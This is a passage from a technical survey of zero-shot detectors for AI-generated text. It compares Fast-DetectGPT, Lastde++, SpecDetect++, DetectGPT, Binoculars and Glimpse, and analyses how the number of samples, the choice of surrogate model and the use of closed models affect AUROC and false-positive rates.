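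In the colour language, the log-probabilities of "red red red" are −0.357, −0.693 and −0.105. Their squared deviations from their mean add up to 0.17, and those of "green green red" to 1.21. The formula gives an average of 1.13 over all contrast samples, and the standard deviation, calculated from all 27 possible sequences, is 1.04. The SpecDetect++ scores are −0.92 for "red red red" and 0.08 for "green green red", compared with Fast-DetectGPT scores of 0.91 and −0.59. Low SpecDetect++ scores and high Fast-DetectGPT scores both indicate machine text, so both detectors rank "red red red" as the more machine-like.

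*SpecDetect* reports a speed test on news articles by GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-J as the only surrogate and a single H800 GPU. The plain SpecDetect score was 16.4% faster than Lastde, and SpecDetect++ was nearly twice as fast as Lastde++. The amount of arithmetic can't explain the difference. For a 200-token passage, Lastde++ computes about 280,000 similarities, which takes roughly ten million operations, while GPT-J's forward pass takes about 2.4 trillion. The difference probably comes from running many small steps one after another, so better code could remove much of it. SpecDetect was also faster than Fast-DetectGPT, but the test used the version of Fast-DetectGPT that draws 10,000 samples, not the exact formula.

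### How much sampling adds

The table shows average AUROC in *SpecDetect*'s black-box tests on news, stories and Reddit answers. GPT-J did all the sampling and scoring. Eight of the twelve source models, released between 2019 and 2024, only continue text. The other four are Phi-4, Qwen3-8B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, which their developers also tuned to follow instructions.

| Detector | Eight untuned models | Four tuned models | All 12 |
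|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.704 | 0.871 | 0.7596 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.860 | 0.917 | 0.8791 |
| Lastde | 0.885 | 0.863 | 0.8776 |
| Lastde++ | 0.924 | 0.927 | 0.9246 |
| SpecDetect | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.8875 |
| SpecDetect++ | 0.928 | 0.922 | 0.9259 |

Sampling raised the average for all three scores, by 0.120 for the likelihood test, 0.047 for Lastde and 0.038 for SpecDetect. Xu and colleagues found similar gains on a slightly different set of 12 models, where the likelihood test rose from 0.7132 to 0.8568 and Lastde from 0.8638 to 0.9147.

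The SpecDetect comparison most clearly shows how much sampling adds to one of the newer scores, because nothing else changes. Lastde++ also differs from Lastde in window size, number of bins and number of scales, so some of its improvement may come from those settings. Likelihood probably gains the most because it depends heavily on how predictable the subject is. Lastde and SpecDetect already measure variation within the passage, which removes some of that dependence before any sampling.

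Sampling also makes the choice of score less important. SpecDetect leads the likelihood test by 0.128 without sampling, while its lead over Fast-DetectGPT with sampling is 0.047. Still, SpecDetect without sampling slightly outscored Fast-DetectGPT, and it needs only the log-probability of each token in the passage, not those of the alternative tokens. It could therefore be useful with a commercial service that returns little else, as long as the passages are of similar length.

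In the black-box setting, where a surrogate model does the scoring, SpecDetect++ and Lastde++ perform about equally well. SpecDetect++ came out ahead on nine of the 12 source models, each time by less than 0.015. SpecDetect++ ignores the order of the tokens almost entirely, while Lastde++ is built around it, so these results show little sign that the sequence of easy and hard words contains extra evidence about the writer. Lastde++ had a small lead in the white-box setting, averaging 0.986 against 0.977 for both SpecDetect++ and Fast-DetectGPT.

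Sampling doesn't always help. In Xu and colleagues' tests on text from Llama 3 8B, it lowered the AUROC of Lastde from 0.997 to 0.990 and that of the likelihood test from 0.996 to 0.994. They suggest that the scores without sampling were already close to perfect and that sampling added some randomness.

Another explanation is that the subtraction removes useful evidence, as it does on ChatGPT's text. Entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.14 on the Llama 3 passages, even further below 0.5 than on ChatGPT's. This explanation would also fit the white-box results for SpecDetect, where sampling lowered the AUROC from 0.993 to 0.963 on Gemma 3 1B and from 0.941 to 0.921 on Phi-4. Those losses are rather large to be the result of random draws.

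### Most of the gain comes from untuned models

The two newer detectors beat Fast-DetectGPT by 0.063 and 0.068 on the eight untuned models, but on the four tuned models Lastde++ led by only 0.010 and SpecDetect++ by 0.005. That small advantage came mainly from Phi-4, where Lastde++ scored 0.853 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.799. Fast-DetectGPT scored slightly higher than both on Qwen3-8B, the most recent of the 12 models.

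Xu and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. On their 11 open models, Lastde++ averaged 0.918 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.855. On GPT-4 Turbo, their scores were almost identical, at 0.8821 and 0.8818. Lastde++ did better on news, with 0.831 against 0.808, but slightly worse on stories and Reddit answers. On GPT-4o, Fast-DetectGPT scored slightly higher, at 0.929 against 0.923. Both detectors were nearly perfect on Claude 3 Haiku.

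They also compared the detectors on a separate collection of texts. On three datasets from GPT-NeoX, an untuned model from 2022, Lastde++ averaged 0.925 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.891. On 15 datasets from Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3, both detectors averaged 0.946. The large average improvement is therefore misleading for a teacher or an editor, who mostly deals with text from tuned chatbots.

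Decoding may explain the difference. Lightly truncating a model's probabilities removes only the least likely words. This changes the average log-probability a little but reduces the variance much more, which would favour a score based on variation. Tuning often makes text more predictable throughout, so log-probability separates tuned text well from human writing. The experiments didn't vary tuning and decoding separately, so this explanation is a guess.

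Xu and colleagues found a version of Lastde++ that beat Fast-DetectGPT on all three closed models, though by no more than 0.003. It divides the average log-probability by the exponential of the standard deviation across scales instead of the standard deviation itself. For standard deviations between 0.04 and 0.08, the exponential lies between 1.04 and 1.08, so the division barely changes the average log-probability. If the standard deviations are similarly small with the settings for Lastde++, this version is nearly the same detector as Fast-DetectGPT. That would also explain why it had a much smaller advantage than the standard Lastde++ on open models.

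## Choosing the number of samples

For each passage, a sampling detector estimates the mean and standard deviation of its contrast samples' scores. Both estimates change noticeably from run to run with ten samples but hardly move with 10,000. The usual settings differ by a factor of 100. Bao and colleagues draw 10,000 samples for Fast-DetectGPT, while Xu and colleagues draw 100 for Lastde++, and SpecDetect++ also uses 100. Whether 100 is enough depends on whether the goal is to compare detectors over many passages or to judge a single passage.

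### The error from a finite sample

Suppose the contrast samples' log-probabilities have a true mean $\tilde{\mu}$ and standard deviation $\tilde{\sigma}$. Their average over $N$ independent samples has a variance of $\tilde{\sigma}^2/N$, so the estimated mean is typically off by $\tilde{\sigma}/\sqrt{N}$. The score is in units of $\tilde{\sigma}$, so this error shifts it by about $1/\sqrt{N}$.

The estimated standard deviation has an error of its own. If the log-probabilities follow a normal curve, the estimated variance typically misses by a fraction $\sqrt{2/(N-1)}$ of its true value. Taking the square root halves a small percentage error, which leaves a typical error of

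$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N-1}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(N-1)}}$$

as a fraction of the standard deviation.

The normal curve is a reasonable assumption for Fast-DetectGPT, because each sample's log-probability is a sum of independent terms, one per token, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. Position 3 of the colour table fits the curve poorly on its own, since one draw in ten there has a far lower log-probability than the rest. But even if all 200 tokens of a passage were like that, the error in the standard deviation would change by less than 1%.

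For normal samples the two errors are independent. A passage whose exact score is $d$ therefore gets an estimated score with a typical error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \frac{d^2}{2(N-1)}}.$$

| Samples | Error in the mean, in standard deviations | Error in the standard deviation | Error in a score of 0 | Error in a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 23.6% | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 7.1% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
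| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.7% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An error in the standard deviation scales the score, so it has no effect on a score of 0 but matters more than the error in the mean once the score passes about 1.4. The formula also underestimates the error for very small samples. With ten samples, a full calculation gives an error of about 0.96 for a score of 3, and the estimated scores are 9% too high on average.

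The five samples in the colour example happened to give a mean within 0.04 standard deviations of the exact value. The typical error with five samples is 0.45 standard deviations, and halving it takes four times as many samples.

### Ten to 100 samples on Gemma text

Xu and colleagues measured how the number of samples affects the performance of five detectors. Gemma 7B, an open Google model from 2024, both generated and scored the text. A sample is a rewrite of the passage for DetectGPT and NPR, and a new ending for DNA-GPT. The figures are AUROC scores.

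| Text | Detector | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | DetectGPT | 0.6140 | 0.6536 | 0.6945 | 0.7164 |
| | NPR | 0.7683 | 0.7710 | 0.7836 | 0.7783 |
| | DNA-GPT | 0.5818 | 0.5843 | 0.5924 | 0.5978 |
| | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.9551 | 0.9585 | 0.9627 | 0.9628 |
| | Lastde++ | 0.9718 | 0.9761 | 0.9792 | 0.9798 |
| Wikipedia | DetectGPT | 0.6860 | 0.7090 | 0.7386 | 0.7671 |
| | NPR | 0.7841 | 0.7939 | 0.8032 | 0.7978 |
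| | DNA-GPT | 0.6701 | 0.6569 | 0.6717 | 0.6768 |
| | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.9567 | 0.9628 | 0.9682 | 0.9672 |
| | Lastde++ | 0.9815 | 0.9840 | 0.9888 | 0.9880 |
| Stories | DetectGPT | 0.6277 | 0.6649 | 0.7264 | 0.7244 |
| | NPR | 0.7549 | 0.7797 | 0.7717 | 0.7723 |
| | DNA-GPT | 0.6292 | 0.6253 | 0.6372 | 0.6307 |
| | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.9674 | 0.9695 | 0.9727 | 0.9732 |
| | Lastde++ | 0.9769 | 0.9783 | 0.9826 | 0.9842 |

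Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 100 raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.011, and most of that gain came by 50 samples. In the same paper's main results, Fast-DetectGPT with 10,000 samples has an AUROC of 0.9640 on news, 0.9679 on Wikipedia text and 0.9750 on stories. Both experiments apparently used the same passages, since their Lastde++ figures match exactly. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 therefore added less than 0.002.

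The choice of score mattered more than the number of samples. Lastde++ with ten samples beat Fast-DetectGPT with 10,000 on all three kinds of text.

### Why so few samples are enough

A simple model predicts these small gains. Suppose the exact scores of human passages and of machine passages each form a normal curve with a variance of 1, and the two curves lie $\delta$ apart. The error in the estimated mean adds a variance of $1/N$ to each curve. The difference between a random machine score and a random human score then has a mean of $\delta$ and a variance of $2(1 + 1/N)$. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

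$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2(1 + 1/N)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $z$.

Fast-DetectGPT's result on news with 100 samples implies a gap of about 2.54. With that one number fixed, the formula predicts the rest.

| Samples | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.956 | 0.9551 |
| 20 | 0.960 | 0.9585 |
| 50 | 0.962 | 0.9627 |
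| 100 | 0.963 | 0.9628 |
| 10,000 | 0.964 | 0.9640 |

Passages differ by about one unit for reasons unrelated to sampling. Using only ten samples adds an error of 0.32, which widens this spread from 1 to only 1.05 because the squares of independent errors add. Using so few samples therefore does little harm when ranking a large set of passages.

The model leaves out the error in the standard deviation, so part of the close agreement is luck. The effect of that error depends on where the two curves lie relative to zero. If human scores average 0 and machine scores average 2.54, the prediction for ten samples falls to 0.947. If the curves lie equally far on either side of zero, the prediction is 0.954, because a wrong scale factor can't change the sign of a score. The measured 0.9551 is slightly above both, but each test used only 150 pairs of texts.

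Sampling slightly lowered the AUROC on text from Llama 3 8B, and Xu and colleagues suggested that the random draws caused this. The calculation predicts that random draws would have a much smaller effect. For Fast-DetectGPT, which drew 10,000 samples, the predicted loss is far below 0.0001, but its AUROC was 0.002 lower than that of the likelihood test. For Lastde++, which drew 100 samples, the predicted loss is less than 0.001, but the measured loss was 0.006. Random draws are therefore too small an effect to explain either result, and it is more likely that the subtraction removed useful evidence.

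### Why DetectGPT needs more

DetectGPT gained far more from extra samples, rising by 0.10 on news. To fit its results, let the noise from a single rewrite have a variance of $c$, measured against a variance of 1 for the passages' exact scores. The formula becomes

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2(1 + c/N)}}\right).$$

For Fast-DetectGPT, $c$ is 1. Fitting the formula to DetectGPT's news results at 10 and 100 rewrites gives a gap of 0.98 and a $c$ of about 48. The formula then predicts 0.647 for 20 rewrites and 0.691 for 50, close to the measured 0.654 and 0.695.

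DetectGPT's gap is thus much smaller than Fast-DetectGPT's, and its noise is much larger. With 100 rewrites, its noise relative to the spread of the passages equals that of Fast-DetectGPT with about two samples. Unlimited rewrites would raise its AUROC to roughly 0.76, still far below that of Fast-DetectGPT with ten samples. The same fit gives a $c$ of about 16 on Wikipedia text and 35 on stories, so the exact value of $c$ is uncertain, but the predicted AUROC ceilings are similar, at 0.78 and 0.76.

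DetectGPT's weakness at small $N$ probably comes from noise in the standard deviation it divides by. NPR also averages over T5's rewrites, but it divides by the log-rank of the passage itself, which involves no sampling. On news, NPR scored 0.768 with ten rewrites and gained only 0.010 from 90 more, so ten rewrites seem to give a good enough average, at least for log-rank.

If rewriting lowers the log-probability of human text as well as machine text, both score well above zero. With only ten rewrites, error in the estimated standard deviation alone would then shift an exact score of 3 by about 0.7, which could easily hide a small difference between human and machine text. Mitchell and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation typically raised AUROC by about 0.02, but with ten rewrites the division may well lower AUROC.

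DNA-GPT, by contrast, gained little from more samples. Its AUROC on news rose only from 0.582 to 0.598, and on the other texts it fluctuated by about as much as it gained. Too few endings can't be its main problem here. The new endings provide little evidence of who wrote the passage, however many the model generates.

Mitchell and colleagues tested DetectGPT on text from GPT-2 and GPT-J, using T5-large to make the rewrites. Accuracy improved up to 100 rewrites and then levelled off, which is why 100 is the usual setting. They used 100 examples from each of three datasets, so a further gain of 0.01 or 0.02 could have gone unnoticed. On Gemma text, DetectGPT with 100 rewrites is between 0.02 and 0.04 below its ceiling, according to the fits. Beyond about 100 rewrites, the gains are small for the extra computation, but the best number depends on the source model.

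Xu and colleagues' results differ between two experiments by more than many of these gains. With 100 rewrites on Gemma 7B text, DetectGPT scored 0.716 on news, 0.767 on Wikipedia text and 0.724 on stories in the sample-count experiment, but 0.681, 0.715 and 0.674 in the main results. NPR's three scores are also lower in the main results, though by less. Since all six scores are lower there, some unstated setting probably changed between the two experiments.

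### Five to 100 samples with a surrogate model

*SpecDetect* reports a similar experiment in the black-box setting. BLOOM 7.1B generated the texts, and GPT-J did the sampling and scoring. The table gives the average AUROC over news, stories and Reddit answers. The figure for 10,000 samples comes from *SpecDetect*'s main results, which appear to use the same passages.

| Detector | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 10,000 |
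|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.815 | 0.821 | 0.832 | 0.839 | 0.842 | 0.846 |
| Lastde++ | 0.897 | 0.902 | 0.911 | 0.920 | 0.922 | – |
| SpecDetect++ | 0.906 | 0.918 | 0.927 | 0.933 | 0.933 | – |

All three detectors were again close to their best results by 50 samples, but small samples lowered their results more than on Gemma text. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.025 lower with ten samples than with 10,000, whereas the expected loss from error in the estimated mean alone is 0.010. Error in the estimated standard deviation could account for the rest if the surrogate gives both human and machine passages scores well away from zero, though AUROC doesn't measure where the scores lie.

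The paper also states that SpecDetect++ with ten samples surpasses Lastde++ with 50. SpecDetect++ does so on news, scoring 0.832 against 0.817, but its average score is slightly lower, at 0.918 against 0.920.

The experiment also tested DNA-GPT, but its figures are hard to use. It averaged 0.843 with ten endings, but only 0.625 in the main results for the same source model and number of endings. Apart from rounding, all its figures in the experiment are multiples of 1/800, as they would be if the test used only about 20 human and 20 machine texts.

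### What extra samples cost

Xu and colleagues present the 100 samples of Lastde++ as an advantage over Fast-DetectGPT's 10,000. Using fewer samples reduces computation by less than a factor of 100, because all the samples share one forward pass and the extra 9,900 add only lookups and additions.

In a multi-call method, the running time grows with the number of samples. Bao and colleagues' timing test suggests that DetectGPT takes roughly 16 seconds per passage with 100 rewrites. At that rate, halving the sampling error would take 400 rewrites and about a minute per passage, and matching Fast-DetectGPT's 10,000 samples would take 26 minutes.

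Lastde++ lies between the two. It needs no further forward passes, but it calculates about 2,800 similarities for every sample, or 28 million for 10,000 samples. This arithmetic is minor compared with the forward pass. Memory can be a problem, because storing all the windows at once would take nearly 500 megabytes at four bytes per number. A program can avoid this by processing the samples in batches and keeping only their scores.

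### The exact formula as the limit of sampling

As $N$ grows, the estimated mean and standard deviation approach their true values. The exact formula for Fast-DetectGPT calculates those values directly from the probability table, so it gives the score that an infinite number of samples would give.

This explains why Bao and colleagues found almost the same accuracy with the formula as with 10,000 samples. With a gap of 2.54, using 10,000 samples instead of the formula should lower the AUROC by less than 0.0001. There is little reason to draw samples for an ordinary Fast-DetectGPT score, since the formula is also about 10% faster and returns the same score on every run with the same models and numerical settings.

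Researchers still draw samples when they run Fast-DetectGPT. In experiments from June 2026, *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* ran it with 10,000 samples, following the original setup. This doesn't harm the accuracy figures, but any timing comparison then includes sampling that Fast-DetectGPT doesn't need.

### Binoculars, which draws no samples

In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) built a detector from almost the same components and calculated the expected value directly from the start. Binoculars uses two closely related models that share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. By default, these are Falcon-7B, an open model from 2023, and Falcon-7B-Instruct, the version tuned to follow instructions.

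The detector calculates the passage's average surprise under Falcon-7B-Instruct. It then calculates how surprising Falcon-7B's predictions would be to Falcon-7B-Instruct on average, which Hans and colleagues call the log cross-perplexity. With $q_j(v)$ for Falcon-7B's probabilities and $\ell_j(v)$ for the log-probabilities from Falcon-7B-Instruct, the score is

$$B(x) = \frac{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \ell_j(x_j)}{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \sum_v q_j(v)\,\ell_j(v)} = \frac{\log p_\theta(x)}{\tilde{\mu}}.$$

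The denominator adds up every token in the vocabulary at every position, just as the exact formula for Fast-DetectGPT does. It is the same $\tilde{\mu}$ that Fast-DetectGPT would use with Falcon-7B as the sampling model and Falcon-7B-Instruct as the scoring model. Substituting $B$ into the sampling discrepancy connects the two scores:

$$\mathbf{d}(x) = (1 - B(x))\,\frac{|\tilde{\mu}|}{\tilde{\sigma}}.$$

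A ratio of 1 therefore corresponds to a Fast-DetectGPT score of 0, and a ratio below 1 to a positive score. The two detectors can disagree about which of two passages is more machine-like only because $|\tilde{\mu}|/\tilde{\sigma}$ varies between passages. Length is one reason it varies. For example, repeating "red red red" raises its Fast-DetectGPT score but leaves its ratio unchanged. Binoculars also doesn't use $\tilde{\sigma}$, the quantity that small samples estimate least accurately.

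Hans and colleagues call the likelihood test's weakness on odd subjects the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist. The answer's average surprise was 2.20, well above the mean for both human and machine text, so a likelihood test would have classified it as human.

Binoculars gave the passage a score of 0.73, which implies an expected surprise of about 3.0. That score is clearly below the detector's threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars classified the passage as machine text. DetectGPT gave it 0.14, just under its threshold of 0.17, and classified it as human. One chosen example can't establish which detector is better, but it shows the correction working on a passage about a strange subject.

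Across a range of document types, Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. *SPADE*, a November 2026 paper on detection, still uses Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT as baselines, each with three pairs of models. It also includes NTS, a newer zero-shot method that scores the passage at a high and a low temperature and uses the difference.

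### When a single decision needs more samples

AUROC hides most of the harm that sampling noise can do to one person, whose verdict shouldn't depend on which samples happened to be drawn. Suppose a school sets a threshold of 2, and a student's essay has an exact score of 1.9. With 100 samples, the estimated score has a typical error of 0.17, so about 28% of runs would flag the essay. With ten samples, nearly half would. With 10,000 samples, the error is below 0.02 and a flag is extremely unlikely.

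Very low false positive rates also require larger samples. The next table assumes that human scores follow a standard normal distribution and that the threshold is based on exact scores, but that the detector estimates scores from a finite sample.

| Intended false positive rate | Actual rate, 10 samples | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.32% | 0.018% | 0.010% |

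Underestimating the standard deviation inflates a passage's score, which causes a large share of the false positives at a high threshold. With ten samples, a detector set to the 0.01% false positive rate that Hans and colleagues use would flag about 32 human texts in 10,000 instead of one. Even with 100 samples, it would flag nearly twice as many as intended. Experiments that report only AUROC can't reveal this, and Hans and colleagues note that AUROC is often unrelated to the detection rate when the false positive rate is below 1%.

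Choosing the threshold from scores calculated with the same number of samples as the detector uses would correct the false positive rate. But the threshold would have to be higher, so the detector would miss more machine-generated text.

Scores that are sums over tokens, including Fast-DetectGPT's, are best computed with the exact formula instead of sampling. Lastde++ needs samples, and the published version of SpecDetect++ also uses them. For these detectors, 100 samples are enough to compare average accuracy across a test set, since increasing the number from 50 to 100 changed the averages by at most 0.002 in either experiment.

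A decision about one passage calls for a number that depends on how close the score is to the threshold. If the threshold is $t$ and the score lies a distance $m$ from it, keeping the typical error to a third of that distance takes about

$$N \approx \frac{9\left(1 + t^2/2\right)}{m^2}$$

samples. With a threshold of 2, a passage half a unit away needs 108 samples, and one a tenth of a unit away needs 2,700. A practical procedure is to draw 100 samples first and then, if the score is within half a unit of the threshold, draw 10,000 from the same probability table. The second step needs no new forward pass. The formula assumes normal scores, which is less safe for Lastde++ because it divides by a small and variable number, so a generous margin makes sense there.

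Anyone who draws samples should also fix and record the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws, so that others can reproduce the score. This doesn't make the score more accurate. A fixed seed can even hide how much the score varies between draws, because a student's essay that gets an unlucky draw will get the same one every time. Repeating the calculation with, say, ten different seeds and reporting the spread of scores shows whether the verdict changes with the seed.

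Researchers who compare detectors should report that spread too, but they usually gain more by adding passages than by adding samples. With 150 human and 150 machine texts, an AUROC of 0.96 has a standard error of about 0.012 from the choice of passages alone. That is more than six times the largest gain Fast-DetectGPT made on Gemma text when the number of samples rose from 100 to 10,000.

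## Choosing the sampling model and the scoring model

Fast-DetectGPT can use one language model for both sampling and scoring or a separate model for each. Two separate models must share a vocabulary, so that every index stands for the same token in both. GPT-2, GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-J meet this condition because they use the same tokenizer, as do Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the pair in Binoculars. If the vocabularies differ, the program may combine the probabilities of two different tokens at entry 500, for example, without producing an error message. One can check a pair by running both tokenizers on a few passages and comparing the lists of integers. The probability tables of a valid pair can still differ in width. GPT-J's has 143 unused columns at the end, which the program must drop before combining it with GPT-Neo's.

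### Changing the sampling model when the source is known

Bao and colleagues compared sampling models on news, Wikipedia and story passages generated by GPT-2, GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-J. The source model always did the scoring, so only the sampling model changed. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three kinds of text.

| Sampling model | GPT-2 text | GPT-Neo text | GPT-J text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
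| The source model itself | 0.9967 | 0.9940 | 0.9866 | 0.9925 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.9967 | 0.9867 | 0.9396 | 0.9743 |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 0.9916 | 0.9940 | 0.9409 | 0.9755 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 0.9986 | 0.9984 | 0.9866 | 0.9945 |

Using GPT-J as the sampling model raised the average from 0.9925 to 0.9945. Bao and colleagues describe this as a 27% improvement because it closes 27% of the gap to a perfect score of 1.0. All of the gain comes from GPT-2 and GPT-Neo text, since GPT-J was already the sampling model for its own text.

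Using a weak sampling model lowered the AUROC more than using a strong one raised it. When GPT-2 generated the samples, the average AUROC fell to 0.9743, and the AUROC on GPT-J's Wikipedia passages fell from 0.9853 to 0.8785.

Bao and colleagues attribute the gain to GPT-J being a more robust model. The arithmetic of the score suggests a more specific reason. If people continue a text at position $j$ with probabilities $h_j(v)$, a human passage's expected lead over its alternatives at that position is

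$$\sum_v \left(h_j(v) - q_j(v)\right)\ell_j(v),$$

where $q_j$ comes from the sampling model and $\ell_j$ from the scoring model. This is zero at every position if the sampling model predicts human writing perfectly. Errors in $q_j$ push the score up at some positions and down at others, for reasons unrelated to who wrote the passage. Larger models usually predict human text better, so GPT-J should introduce less of this noise.

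### One surrogate or two

When the source model is unknown, surrogate models have to do both the sampling and the scoring. Bao and colleagues used GPT-J for sampling and GPT-Neo 2.7B for scoring, because GPT-Neo was the best scoring model overall among GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J. On text from GPT-3, however, with GPT-J sampling, the average AUROC was 0.875 with GPT-2 as the scoring model, 0.870 with GPT-Neo and 0.852 with GPT-J. Most of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-J came from answers to biomedical questions, where the AUROC was 0.759 with GPT-2 and 0.666 with GPT-J. On stories, GPT-J had a tiny lead.

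Xu and colleagues used GPT-J in both roles and state that this worked better on their data than the original pair, but they give no figures for the comparison. The two teams' published results suggest the opposite. Both teams tested Fast-DetectGPT with surrogate models on news and stories from GPT-2, OPT-2.7B, OPT-13B, BLOOM 7.1B, Llama 13B and Llama 2 13B. Bao and colleagues' pair averaged 0.859 on news and 0.943 on stories. Xu and colleagues' single model averaged 0.740 and 0.908, and scored lower on both kinds of text for all six source models.

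The teams used different passages, but the passages were probably about equally hard, because the teams' Fast-DetectGPT results in the white-box setting were nearly identical. Decoding settings don't seem to explain the difference either. When both teams generated GPT-2 news with top-k sampling (k = 40), the pair scored 0.981 and the single model 0.852. A pair is therefore worth trying first if there is enough memory for two models.

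### What is lost when the source is unknown

For text from Bao and colleagues' five main source models, sampling and scoring with the GPT-J and GPT-Neo pair instead of the source model lowered the average AUROC from 0.9887 to 0.9677. This understates the loss because the five include GPT-J and GPT-Neo. For the three models outside the pair, GPT-2, OPT-2.7B and GPT-NeoX, the average fell from 0.988 to 0.960.

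The losses were larger for four other source models. Each cell shows the AUROC with the source model used for both sampling and scoring, then the AUROC with the surrogate pair.

| Source model | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 0.9721 → 0.9207 | 0.9893 → 0.9590 | 0.9953 → 0.9367 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 0.9890 → 0.8886 | 0.9953 → 0.9588 | 0.9983 → 0.9779 |
| Llama 13B | 0.9473 → 0.7306 | 0.8717 → 0.8028 | 0.9892 → 0.8925 |
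| Llama 2 13B | 0.9346 → 0.6968 | 0.8772 → 0.7627 | 0.9939 → 0.9085 |

On news text generated by Llama 13B, the detector misranked about one pair of texts in 19 when it had access to the source model, and more than one in four when it used surrogate models.

Bao and colleagues suspect that the surrogates' training data overlapped too little with the source models'. GPT-J and GPT-Neo were both trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text. OPT-13B's training data included the Pile, while Llama 13B was trained on a different mixture. Averaged over the three kinds of text, the loss from using surrogates was 0.047 on OPT-13B and 0.127 on Llama 13B, which fits the explanation. But the loss was smaller on GPT-2 (0.013), which was not trained on the Pile, than on GPT-NeoX (0.035), which was.

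Size may explain that reversal, since GPT-NeoX has 20 billion parameters and GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. But it can't explain why Llama 13B, which is smaller than GPT-NeoX, loses far more. Llama 13B was also trained on several times as much text as OPT-13B, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. The causes are hard to separate with so few models.

Tuning a language model may make its text easier to detect. On average, the same two surrogates did better on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4 than on text from the untuned Llama models, which are smaller and only continue text.

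### Newer surrogates can be worse

If a mismatch between old surrogates and new source models causes the losses, a newer surrogate should help. Bao and colleagues tested this in their 2024 paper *Glimpse*. They ran Fast-DetectGPT on news, stories and biomedical answers generated by ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They pooled the three kinds of text, since a detector with a single threshold would have to handle all three.

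| Surrogate | Released | GPT-4 text | Average, five source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J and GPT-Neo 2.7B | 2021 | 0.900 | 0.906 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 2023 | 0.574 | 0.679 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 0.686 | 0.746 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 0.727 | 0.787 |

The old pair did much better than the newer models, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because each newer model had to fill both roles alone. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of surrogates by always using a single model for both roles. Llama 3 8B performed poorly on news from GPT-4 Turbo with all five detectors they tried, including Fast-DetectGPT and Lastde++. In their main tests, GPT-J by itself had scored above 0.8 on such text with both of these detectors.

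A possible reason is that newer models already assign high probability to the tidy, conventional wording that chatbots produce, which leaves machine text less room to be more predictable than expected. Microsoft trained Phi-2, which did worst of all, partly on text that other models had generated. Neither team tested this explanation.

Newer surrogate models can be useful for languages other than English. Llama 3 8B outperformed the older pair, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, on ChatGPT text in four of the six such languages tested, probably because the older models were trained mainly on English.

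### Glimpse: scoring with a closed model

*Glimpse* also shows how to use a commercial model as the surrogate. Such a service returns log-probabilities only for the passage's tokens and a few top candidates at each position (five by default in these experiments), so Glimpse estimates the missing probabilities in one of three ways.

The simplest assumes that the probabilities shrink by a constant factor $\lambda$ from each rank to the next. If the service returns the top $K$ probabilities $p_1$ to $p_K$, the estimate for the rank $k$ below them is

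$$p(k) = p_K \,\lambda^{\,k-K}, \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{p_{\text{rest}}}{p_K + p_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $p_{\text{rest}}$ is the probability that the top $K$ leave over. This value of $\lambda$ makes the whole list sum to 1 if the list is long. If the list is too short for the approximation, the program adjusts $\lambda$ in repeated steps until the sum is right.

In the "President" example, the top three tokens have probabilities of 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11, which leaves 0.28 for the rest. The factor is 0.28 / 0.39, or 0.72, so the estimated probability is 0.079 for the fourth token, 0.057 for the fifth and so on. These estimated tokens contribute −0.95 to the mean log-probability, the same as the top three, for a total of −1.90. "Joe" has a log-probability of −0.99, which is 0.91 above that mean. Ignoring the missing tokens would have given a mean of −0.95, and "Joe" would have scored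 slightly below it even though it is the most probable token. In Bao and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5 as the scoring model, setting the missing probabilities to zero lowered the average AUROC from 0.963 to 0.931.

The second method uses Zipf's law, which describes how word frequencies fall with rank in ordinary language:

$$p(k) = p_K \left(\frac{\beta}{k - K + \beta}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Many combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give nearly the right sum, so the program searches a table of 10,000 combinations for one that is also close to the typical English values of 1 and 2.7. The third method is a small neural network that takes the top log-probabilities and predicts the rest. Bao and colleagues trained it on full distributions from GPT-Neo 2.7B, so they didn't need texts labelled as human or machine.

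The network gave the most accurate distributions and the constant factor the least accurate, but all three methods detected machine-generated text about equally well. The table gives results for the constant factor. Babbage and Davinci are OpenAI models that only continue text, and the last column also includes Claude 3 Sonnet.

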